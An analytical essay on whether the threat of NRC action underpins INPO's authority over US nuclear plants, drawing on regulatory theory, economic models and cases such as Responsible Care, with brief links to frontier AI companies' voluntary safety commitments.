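# The threat of federal regulation behind INPO's authority over US nuclear plants, and its counterpart for frontier AI

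## INPO, the NRC and the claim to be tested

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, nonprofit body that inspects every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. The companies that run the plants founded it in 1979, pay for it and fill most of the seats on its board. It has no legal power over them, yet they open their plants to its teams, accept its grades and, by most accounts, act on what it finds. One explanation is that part of INPO's authority comes from the government, through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants and can shut down a plant or impose stricter rules on all of them.

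Other industries have looked to INPO as a model, so the explanation for its authority matters outside nuclear power. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the federal commission on the spill, wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made voluntary safety promises, and the worth of those promises may depend on whether any government threat backs them.

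### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On March 28, 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design-related problems and worker errors. About half the core melted, according to the agency's older *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, but the containment building held, and the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The accident remains the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

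Utility executives started planning a joint response within weeks. William Lee, INPO's chairman, told the NRC's commissioners in March 1980 that many in the industry had seen by April and May of 1979 that they needed a way to help each other on safety. Until then, he said, "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation". The transcript of that meeting, NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), also records Lee saying that the companies now understood their "interdependence", meaning that the future of each company's reactors depended on how the others ran theirs.

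Four industry groups announced the plan on June 28, 1979. Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, reported to the commissioners that when the organizers met with NRC staff that August, they still had some 250 utility chief executives to win over. The organizers also expected to make participation in INPO a condition of joining a mutual insurance plan for the costs of a future accident. Roger Mattson ran the NRC task force that was working out which safety problems exposed by the accident called for action on the licenses of operating reactors. The utilities were therefore designing INPO while the NRC was preparing new requirements for them.

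The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, published its report that October. It called for strict federal standards, and also for an industry program, because meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety. The industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence", it wrote, and it suggested the "recently created" INPO as a possible vehicle. INPO's present-day account of its origins says the Kemeny commission helped influence the decision to create it. That can be true only loosely, since the announcement came four months before the report. That summer, the utilities faced a presidential commission at work, an NRC task force and a ruined reactor. Either a wish to head off regulation or fear of another accident would explain their haste. Lee's account to the NRC commissioners stressed the fear of an accident,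 but he had little reason to tell the regulator about any wish to avoid regulation.

By that meeting, INPO had a budget of $11 million and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It also had two teams carrying out what its first president, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, called pilot evaluations.

### What an evaluation involves

INPO has a budget of about $110 million and about 375 people, and every company with a license to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. These figures come from INPO's account, dated January 2025, which is the last part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

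A team visits each plant about every two years. The visits alternate between a peer review under the program of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with roughly 18 to 25 experts, and an INPO site visit, whose team size depends on the plant's record. The reviewers examine areas including operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and fire protection. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and judge the plant's safety culture, meaning how far its managers and workers put nuclear safety ahead of everything else. They then compare their findings with INPO's written standards, score the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and present the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. Since 2014, INPO has also followed each plant's data between visits.

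*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes the process more fully, as it stood around 2010. An inspection took five to six weeks: two preparing with data from the plant, two on site, one writing, and perhaps another going over the results with INPO's president. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. Another third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who came for that one inspection and could not work for the company under review. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the utility chief executives alone in a private room and revealed the grade of every site. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting.

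INPO cannot fine or close a plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), an audit by Congress's investigative office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. When a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO has no power to order one, so the company or the NRC would have to do so. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

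Suspension from INPO would hurt a company mostly through its insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the plants' owners set up to cover damage and outages at their own sites, sees INPO's ratings and charges more to insure sites with poor ones. It also requires license holders to be active INPO members or to show how they will obtain equivalent oversight. No company has tried the alternative, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing coverage from one that did.

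### Compliance and excellence

The NRC writes binding regulations, issues operating licenses, inspects plants and can take enforcement action against a licensee (a company that holds one of its licenses) that breaks a rule or a license condition. It requires plants to comply with its rules, while INPO holds them to what it calls excellence, a level of performance that often exceeds federal requirements. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, who has also worked at INPO, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

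A plant can therefore satisfy the NRC and still worry INPO. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at a public session in March 2026 that some plants had met every federal requirement while INPO was already seeing a decline that the NRC had not yet identified (transcript in NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

This gap is a problem for the claim that the NRC explains INPO's authority. If a plant breaks no rule, the NRC has much less ground for acting against it, whatever grade INPO has given. Most of INPO's findings may carry no direct federal threat. But if INPO finds a violation that the utility fails to report, it has committed to making sure the NRC is told. Around 2010, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, it also notified the agency when it found serious problems at a specific plant. And a company that leaves INPO's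 findings unaddressed will probably break a rule eventually.

### The claim and its three forms

The claim is that utilities act on INPO's findings partly because their executives believe that ignoring them raises the chance of federal action. The NRC need not be the only reason, or even the main one, and federal action need never come, as long as executives think it might. That action could take three forms.

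| Threat | What the government would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-level | Use its existing powers against one company or plant | The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after repeated INPO warnings |
| Industry-wide | Write new binding rules for every company | In 1993 the NRC issued a rule on the training of personnel that applies to all plants |
| Replacement | Take over the private body's own work | The NRC could judge plants' training programs itself, where it now accepts the approval of a board that INPO supports |

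Each of these threats would affect different parties. An order against one plant would hurt the company that ignored INPO. New rules for everyone would cost well-run companies at least as much as careless ones, so the threat of them would most likely lead good performers to press bad ones to improve. Replacement would deprive the utilities of an arrangement they control and INPO of part of its reason to exist, which gives INPO itself a motive to be strict. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency "has delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO" in training. The NRC could presumably take back a task it delegated so informally.

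The Peach Bottom case can support two explanations of INPO's authority. *Changing Business as Usual* treats it as the moment when INPO proved its power. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, including workers asleep on the job. After a federal order closed the plant, an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives eventually lost their posts. But more than two years of complaints from INPO had failed to fix the plant's problems, and the executives lost their posts only after the federal order.

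Other explanations for INPO's authority do not depend on the threat of federal regulation. A serious accident at one plant would damage every nuclear company, which is why Joseph Rees called his book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Insurers also consider INPO's ratings when they set premiums, and few chief executives want to defend a poor rating, such as a 4, in front of their peers.

INPO prefers these explanations. Its account in the NRC report lists six characteristics that make its model work, including the engagement of chief executives, accountability and confidentiality. Fear of the NRC is not among them, nor is it among the five elements that James Ellis, INPO's president at the time of the oil spill, set out in a later presentation. These omissions are weak evidence, since a self-regulating industry would rather credit itself than the government. Robert Willard, the current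 president, said at the March 2026 session that a strong, independent regulator "benefits us", but he was talking about the NRC's standing in the world, not INPO's authority over its members.

The shared cost of an accident is also hard to separate from the claim, because much of that cost reaches other companies through governments. Three Mile Island led the NRC to tighten its oversight of the whole industry, and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power. In the rival explanation, the government steps in only after an accident, while the claim holds that ignoring INPO is enough to raise the risk of government intervention.

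### Why the claim is hard to test

INPO has never operated without the NRC, which is older and has regulated every US plant that INPO has evaluated. Every licensee has belonged to INPO continuously, so there is no group of US plants outside it to compare with the rest. INPO also keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so outsiders seldom learn which findings a company neglected and what happened next.

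A threat that works leaves almost no trace. If executives fix problems because they fear the NRC, the NRC has no occasion to act, and the record looks just like that of an industry that never needed a regulator. The great improvement in plant performance since the 1980s cannot settle whether the threat mattered, because every explanation predicts that improvement.

The NRC has long been strong and INPO's membership universal, but both have recently begun to change. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi 2026) summarizes a discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff, who were alarmed by the removal of a commissioner and two top officials in 2025 and by a new White House role in the agency's rulemaking. The NRC also plans fewer inspections. Meanwhile, several reactor start-ups are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal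 pilot program for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create for very small reactors.

One participant in the discussion that Bowen and Ponangi summarize said that developers such as TerraPower were content to work with the NRC, while the start-ups that disdained INPO were not working with the NRC. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). This pattern is what the claim would predict, but it would also appear if some founders simply dislike oversight of any kind. Most of these firms have also yet to build a reactor.

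Better evidence would separate the explanations. It would count for the claim if:

- utilities dealt with INPO's findings faster once the NRC had turned its attention to their plant;
- industry programs advanced while a federal rule was pending and stalled when the prospect faded;
- managers, asked in private, named the NRC among their reasons for listening to INPO;
- peer reviewers had less influence in countries where no regulator backs them up.

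Evidence against the claim would include companies responding just as fully to INPO findings on matters that no NRC rule covers, or INPO keeping the same influence through a long cut in federal inspection. A foreign peer-review body that won the same obedience under a weak regulator would be stronger evidence against it. A plant that neglected INPO's warnings while the NRC was watching would weaken the claim in a different way, because it would suggest that the threat exists but has little effect on behavior.

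Evidence on these points is uneven. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a threat of regulation should make firms regulate themselves, and others have measured the effects of such threats in other industries. The evidence on nuclear power consists of the NRC's legal powers, documents on operator training since 1982, audits, testimony, and the histories of two troubled plants, Millstone and Davis-Besse. WANO, whose reviewers work under many different governments, is the nearest thing to a comparison group. AI companies' voluntary commitments have a much shorter history, and the first question about them is which government powers, if any, could back them.

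## Theory: when a threat of regulation makes firms regulate themselves

### The shadow of hierarchy

INPO may draw a kind of influence from the NRC that political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), Héritier and Lehmkuhl, citing the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, use "hierarchy" to mean the legislative and executive decisions that steer government action. Companies operate under this shadow when they write their own rules knowing that government could write harsher ones. Legislators may threaten to pass an adverse law unless the companies change their behavior, or they may offer an inducement. The companies' response depends on how likely they think the law is and what they expect it to contain.

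The threat of regulation can come from executive decisions as well as laws. In nuclear power, executive decisions are probably the more important threat, because the NRC can act without a vote in Congress. Most of the theory is about legislatures and polluting firms, so it must be adapted somewhat to apply to INPO.

Self-regulation under threat can resemble more formal arrangements. Under delegation, a government gives a task to another body and keeps some control, for example through the budget or by monitoring the work. Under co-regulation, officials and companies write the rules together. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also describe "regulated self-regulation", in which companies write rules within a framework that legislation sets. Any of these may include a threat, but a threat can also operate without a formal arrangement. INPO's plant evaluations come closest to that last case, while its role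 in training looks more like delegation.

Some private rules work without state backing. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) surveys examples that include the medieval Maghribi traders and the mining camps of the American West. Members of such groups follow the rules because they benefit when others do the same, and the group excludes those who cheat. Among diamond dealers, a trader who ignores an arbitration ruling may have his photograph displayed in every exchange in the world federation, according to research by Lisa Bernstein described in Scott's *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*. Ogus reports that informal control is most efficient where the group is small, its members meet repeatedly in person and power is widely spread. The utility chief executives who gather each year to hear one another's INPO grades are such a group. Theory therefore also supports the idea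 that peer pressure alone explains INPO's authority.

A government's threat to regulate may also be weak because the government is divided. Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the threat of a law on plastics and paper became less credible when two departments of the European Commission disagreed over whether to legislate. A threat that gets companies to adopt a program may not get them to carry it out, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl treat adoption and implementation as separate effects.

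### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with their harshest sanction. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's measures as a pyramid. In Scott's version, education and advice form the broad base, followed by warnings, civil penalties and injunctions, criminal penalties, and, at the top, loss of the company's license. The regulator starts at the base and moves up only when a company fails to comply. Once the company complies, the regulator forgives it and returns to the base.

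Whether mild measures work depends on the company. Some companies want to comply, and advice is enough for them. Others, whom the literature calls "amoral calculators", comply only when it is profitable, so they follow advice only because they know harsher measures could come next. A third group lacks the ability to comply. Neither advice nor threats will help these companies, so the regulator has to build up their competence or revoke their licenses. Formal enforcement is slow, expensive and uncertain, as Scott points out, and a regulator that cannot escalate has little to back up its advice.

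INPO has a short enforcement pyramid, which runs from the exit meeting through the company's chief executive and board to suspension. Scott observes that members fear expulsion only if they need to belong, and that a body tends to treat its members gently if it depends on them more than they depend on it. If the threat of federal regulation is behind INPO's authority, the NRC supplies the pyramid's missing upper levels. But two organizations then share the pyramid, and INPO cannot decide when the NRC will escalate. Managers' competence also complicates the evidence. Peach Bottom's managers left INPO's complaints unresolved for more than two years, perhaps because they did not fear the NRC or because they did not know how to run the plant better.

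### Bargaining under a threat

Economists have modeled how the threat of regulation affects what firms agree to do voluntarily. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modeled a regulator that bargains with a polluting firm over how much the firm will clean up. If the two fail to agree, a law follows with some fixed probability. Segerson and Miceli proved that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. A more probable law generally leads to more cleanup, and if the law is probable enough, cleanup can reach the best level for society, though it may not. Their journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), became a reference point for later models.

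An illustration with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Let *a* stand for an industry's safety effort and let it cost *a*²/2, so that each further step costs more than the one before. A law would demand *a* = 10, which costs 50, and would add 10 in compliance costs such as paperwork, for a total of 60. With neither a law nor an agreement, the industry would make no effort. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, give the condition for accepting a voluntary standard: it must cost the firm no more than the firm expects to pay if it refuses. If *p* is the chance of the law, the industry accepts any standard for which

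*a*²/2 ≤ *p* × 60.

| Chance of the law | Expected cost of refusing | Strictest standard the industry accepts | Average effort if the government tries for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | about 3.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 30 | about 7.7 | 5 |
| 90% | 54 | about 10.4 | 9 |

If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, a government that tries for it gets an effort of 10 half the time and none otherwise, or 5 on average. Any voluntary standard between 5 and 7.7 therefore suits both sides, and their bargaining power determines where they settle. The industry will accept more than 5 partly because it avoids the extra costs of complying with a law. It also prefers a certain, moderate standard to a gamble between none and a strict one, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before.

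When the chance of the law passing drops from 50 to 10 percent, the industry will spend a fifth as much, but the standard it accepts falls by a little over half. A weak threat can therefore still lead to the cheap improvements. At 90 percent, the industry would accept a stricter standard than the law would require, to avoid the compliance costs.

Fleckinger and Glachant added that the chance of a law depends partly on how much effort the regulator puts into getting a bill through the legislature. A firm that cleans up a little beforehand leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator tries less hard. They proved that this early cleanup leaves society better off if the regulator can only legislate, but worse off if the two sides then negotiate an agreement, because the cleanup weakens the threat behind the agreement.

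### Acting before the government does

Models in which firms move first fit INPO's origins better than models of a negotiated deal, since the utilities did not wait for the NRC's new requirements. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe such a case as a game in three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to bear the cost of organizing and lobbying for a law. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and what each side spends shapes the law.
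3. The firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules have emerged.

Firms can prevent a law by cutting pollution just enough that consumers no longer think fighting for one is worth the cost. If organizing is very expensive, consumers don't try, and the firms do nothing. As organizing gets cheaper, the threat grows and the firms cut more. But if it becomes too cheap, keeping consumers out of politics may cost the firms more than the political fight would, and they may give up on self-regulation and let the government regulate them. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that public subsidies for consumer groups can leave both consumers and firms worse off.

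They also proved that when firms head off a law, both firms and consumers are better off than in a political fight, as long as neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works. They found some support for the model's central prediction in US data from 1987 to 1992. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower toxic releases per dollar of output, though these states may also differ in ways the study did not capture.

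*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004) showed that voluntary programs do not always work best under a strong threat of regulation. The usual view, which *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) attributes to several scholars, is that they do. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a campaign group decides whether to pay for a political fight that it may lose. When the law is unlikely to pass, the industry can keep the group out of politics with a small concession. When the law is almost certain to pass, the industry will give up a good deal to avoid it. In between, the industry may do nothing and risk the law passing.

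If effort *z* costs the industry *z*², the law would require effort of 0.5, and the group pays a fixed cost of 0.05 to fight, their formulas imply voluntary action when the law's chance of passing is between 10 and about 17 percent, none between about 17 and 75 percent, and action again above that. The pattern differs from the table because the industry has no deal with the government and must satisfy a third party, which demands more as the law becomes more likely.

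Lyon and Maxwell also found that uncertainty about the group's resolve can increase voluntary effort, since an industry may do more than it otherwise would to make sure it satisfies even its most determined opponents. They suggested this as a reason some US companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, when the federal government rejected mandatory limits. A quiet period at the NRC would therefore be poor evidence that utilities had stopped worrying about it.

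### After the promise

Most voluntary agreements have no legal force. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) models when a firm will comply with an agreement if the only penalty for breaking it is a later law. The firm lobbies the legislature, so its penalty is the cost of the law plus the cost of the lobbying. The firm discounts this penalty because it comes later, and complies only if doing so costs no more than the discounted penalty.

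Yet the same firm will sign any agreement, however strict, because signing postpones the law. So a signature alone is weak evidence that a threat is working.

Glachant proved that if firms could be relied on to comply, an agreement would always be possible and would always improve on the law, which lobbying has weakened, though it would still fall short of what is best for society. If firms can break the agreement, going straight to the law is sometimes better. By weakening the law, lobbying then makes it a worse alternative to the agreement, but also a weaker punishment for breaking it.

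Suppose the industry in the illustration accepts the standard of 7.7, at a cost of 30, when the law has a 50 percent chance of passing. An election then reduces that chance to 10 percent. Keeping the promise still costs 30, but breaking it now costs only 6 on average, so the industry has an incentive to reduce its effort toward 3.5. Delay can also weaken the threat, even without an election. If the law would take two years to arrive and the industry discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the expected penalty falls from 30 to about 25, which supports a standard of only about 7.

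Firms would keep some of their voluntary measures if the threat of regulation faded. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot reverse these measures, for instance because they have built them into their production technology, and Lyon and Maxwell assume the same. A utility that has bought a training simulator will still own it when the threat fades, but it has to pay each year for enough staff, regular drills and managers with time to look for small problems. INPO deals largely with matters like these, so if the NRC's threat does support INPO's authority, a weaker NRC should affect them first.

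### Free riding

The illustration has so far treated the industry as a single decision-maker. Now suppose that it consists of ten companies, each facing the costs given above, and that each company that ignores the voluntary standard raises the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. If all ten ignore it, the chance is 50 percent, as before. But if one company alone ignores it, that company's expected costs rise by only 3 (5 percent of 60). Each company will therefore follow a standard that costs it up to 3, which means an effort of about 2.4, although the ten together would have accepted an effort of 7.7.

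Such free riding makes an agreement less likely in Segerson and Miceli's model with several firms. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, it reduces the cases in which firms head off a law but doesn't eliminate them. A company will still do its part if its own failure would be enough to get the law imposed on everyone. In the illustration, if a single defector raised the chance of the law to 50 percent, each company would again accept 7.7.

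Other work suggests that a voluntary program can survive free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions, and found that some firms still have reason to take part while others hold back. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, studied a similar problem in laboratory experiments. The results depended critically on the severity of the threatened tax and on participants' chance to communicate. INPO gives utility executives a chance to communicate, and its grades show them who is falling behind.

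Free riding weakens the industry-wide threat far more than the plant-level one. A company can rely on others to prevent new rules for everyone, but not to protect it when the NRC acts against its own plant. The industry therefore has a reason to set up a body that watches its members. On this reasoning, the industry-wide threat would better explain why utilities created INPO and pay for it, while the plant-level threat would better explain why a particular company does what INPO asks.

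### Credibility and its costs

A threat of regulation has little effect if firms don't believe it. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses game theory and ten case studies to examine when firms should take a legislator's threat seriously. Legislators can make their threats credible by committing themselves in advance or building a reputation for following through. Emotion can also make a threat credible, presumably because an angry legislator may carry out a threat that a calculating one would drop.

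Halfteck nevertheless concluded that legislators should not use such threats at all, because a threat can achieve what a majority might never have voted for, without facing the president's veto or review by the courts. That objection concerns legitimacy, but there are also doubts about the results. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, showed that voluntary agreements can raise firms' costs and leave society worse off.

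Threats can also crowd out voluntary effort. An engineer who reports small faults out of professional pride may report fewer once a report can bring a penalty. A company that thought of safety as its own job may come to see it as satisfying the regulator, which is roughly the attitude William Lee said the industry had before Three Mile Island.

Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, identified a related danger that does not depend on pride. People who face a threat may gain by misleading the other side about the costs or benefits of what they do, and the threat can encourage the behavior it was meant to stop. A nuclear plant has plenty of opportunity to mislead, because its staff know far more about its condition than any visitor. INPO's confidentiality may be valuable partly because it lets staff speak without fearing the NRC.

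The economic models cannot show how much a threat of regulation crowds out willing effort, because they don't include such effort. Fleckinger and Glachant, for example, assume that a firm has already done everything that pays for itself, so any further step is a pure cost. Scott reports that companies that exceed legal requirements often do so for market position, reputation or standing in their community, with little thought of formal enforcement. If most utilities are like that, a stronger threat from the NRC would add little and might do harm. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting with advice and keeping penalties in the background, where willing firms can ignore them.

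### Five tests of a credible threat

The theory suggests five tests of whether a government threat could support a private body's authority. A threat that fails one may still work for a time as a bluff, and insurance premiums or professional pride may matter more than a threat that passes all five.

1. The power exists, or the government can soon obtain it. A law that may never pass, or that will take years, loses force on both counts. A regulator that can act tomorrow under powers it already holds has neither problem, which gives the NRC's authority over an individual plant an advantage over any bill in Congress.

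2. The government can see failure. Glachant's regulator knows when a firm has broken its word, but a real one may not. Anna Alberini and Kathleen Segerson, whom Lyon and Maxwell quote, ask for "a reliable means of monitoring success" alongside a credible threat. A private body that keeps its findings secret makes this harder, unless it reports the worst cases or the regulator has inspectors of its own.

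3. Using the power does not hurt the government more than it helps. Fleckinger and Glachant's regulator pushes for a law only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. Closing a reactor takes electricity off the grid and may bring political attack, so companies may doubt that a regulator would do it for anything short of a grave failing. They may take a milder sanction more seriously because the regulator can afford to use it.

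4. Firms expect its use. The chance that matters in the table is the one companies have in mind, and it can differ widely from the true one. The regulator's past conduct is probably their best guide. Besides asking managers, researchers can look at how other companies behave after the regulator has punished one of them.

5. Obeying the private body lowers the chance that the government will act. If the law has a 50 percent chance whatever the industry does, voluntary effort only adds to the industry's costs. A utility must therefore believe that fixing what INPO finds will help keep the NRC away, for instance because the NRC relaxes where INPO is satisfied. This may be the hardest test for the claim to pass, given the gap between INPO's standards and the federal rules.

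## Studies of regulatory threats in other industries

Outside nuclear power, researchers can sometimes compare companies that joined a self-regulation program with companies that did not, or follow an industry before and after a government threatened to regulate it. Most of the studies below deal with pollution, where a company's neighbors bear much of the harm. A reactor accident also ruins the company that causes it, so the results apply only partly to INPO.

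### Two environmental agreements in Europe

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, asked whether the threat of legislation leads European industries to adopt environmental agreements. They studied one case in plastics and one in paper, and concluded that the threat did make companies willing to regulate themselves.

The threat weakened once the agreements had prevented a law. Companies then carried out their commitments under what Héritier and Eckert call a weak shadow of hierarchy. One industry performed better than the other, which they attribute to differences in market incentives. The government had given companies a reason to make commitments, but how well they kept them depended more on whether doing so was profitable.

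Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Both industries faced a threat, so we can't tell from them what an industry would have done without one, and plastics and paper differ in many ways besides their markets. Still, the sequence fits Glachant's model, in which a firm will agree to almost anything to postpone a law. The NRC is in a different position because it keeps inspecting plants after the industry has made its promise.

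### A threat that broke up an agreement

A European attempt to agree on a standard freight container ended with the opposite of what the theory predicts. International shipping containers fit European warehouse pallets poorly, so carriers within Europe had developed many incompatible containers of their own. In the mid-1990s, companies that combine road and rail transport began working on a common design in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement, under which the larger container would hold up to 33 pallets, against 25 in the comparable international one.

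In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed things up by proposing to recognize the design as an official but voluntary European standard. It hinted that it would later require or subsidize the standard if the industry did not adopt it, but never said exactly what it would do. Rumors spread of tax breaks for the new container and a deadline for withdrawing all others, and officials avoided questions about them. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, drew on 18 interviews and found that companies took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department was known for imposing legislation.

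The agreement then collapsed, and CEN never held a vote on the standard. Road haulers, coastal shippers and barge operators had stayed out of the committee because taking part was expensive, but now they joined to change the standard or stop it. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels could fit four international containers side by side but only three of the new ones, which would cut their capacity by a quarter.

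Opponents also fought the proposal in the legislature. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped it after one round of discussion. The European Parliament backed the proposal but narrowed the container to fit container ships, so it could no longer carry pallets as intended. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008. It had also begun to allow a longer container that the old rules had been phasing out, so regulation ended up looser than before, as Meyer (2013) later emphasized.

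In Meyer's explanation, a small group of companies with similar interests usually writes private standards, and the rest do not think it worth taking part. A credible threat to make the standard compulsory gives everyone a reason to take part, and the more their interests differ, the harder it is to agree. Carrying out the threat also requires the consent of other public bodies, and opponents can lobby each of them. Meyer disputes the assumption that companies always want to avoid regulation. The road and rail companies may have welcomed a law that forced their container on their competitors.

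In most of the economic models, the whole industry would dislike the threatened rules. Here the government offered to enforce one group's design against everyone else, so the companies that disliked the design fought it in the committee and in the legislature. The agreement might have collapsed even without the threat. Six years after the preliminary deal, the wider industry had still not adopted the standard, and a new Commission that was less interested in moving freight off the roads took office during the dispute.

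INPO is less exposed to this danger. Every utility with a reactor already belongs, so a threat would not bring in new members, and the NRC can act against a plant without a legislature's consent. The threat of new industry-wide rules is more vulnerable, because rules that favored some plants over others could divide the utilities.

### Responsible Care, a program without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is an example of self-regulation by a private body with almost no means of punishing its members. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, from pollution prevention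 to emergency response. The codes called for continuing cuts in waste but set no amounts. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic-release reports that US plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and line of business.

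Large, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others in the same business were more likely to belong. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the program began, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. But this control relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can detect only a large effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

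They blamed opportunism. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders, so a careless company could benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. They thought INPO avoided this problem because the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they took from Joseph Rees. They proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

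That proposal is close to the claim about INPO, but it rests on a comparison of two industries that differ in other ways. King and Lenox noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Chemical companies also had a powerful federal regulator, the EPA, but they graded themselves, and no outsider had to check the grades. INPO inspected its members, and King and Lenox report that it had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC. The comparison suggests that a regulator does little to help a private program unless the regulator can find out which members are failing.

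### Later work on the chemical industry

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which can distort comparisons between members and non-members. The program may look less effective than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, or more effective if they join to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised this objection to King and Lenox's results. They also distrusted the production figures behind some of the estimates of plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio to the previous year as 0.8, 8 or 80.

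To deal with self-selection, they used conditions at a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly changing what a particular plant emits. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join, but it would not by itself cut pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they again found that the program did not reduce members' pollution relative to output, which they roughly approximated by number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6 percent a year, so joining set a plant back by a year or more. The method fails if Dow uses a technique in Louisiana that it developed in New Jersey, as a well-run company might.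 Still, two different methods have failed to show that the program reduced pollution.

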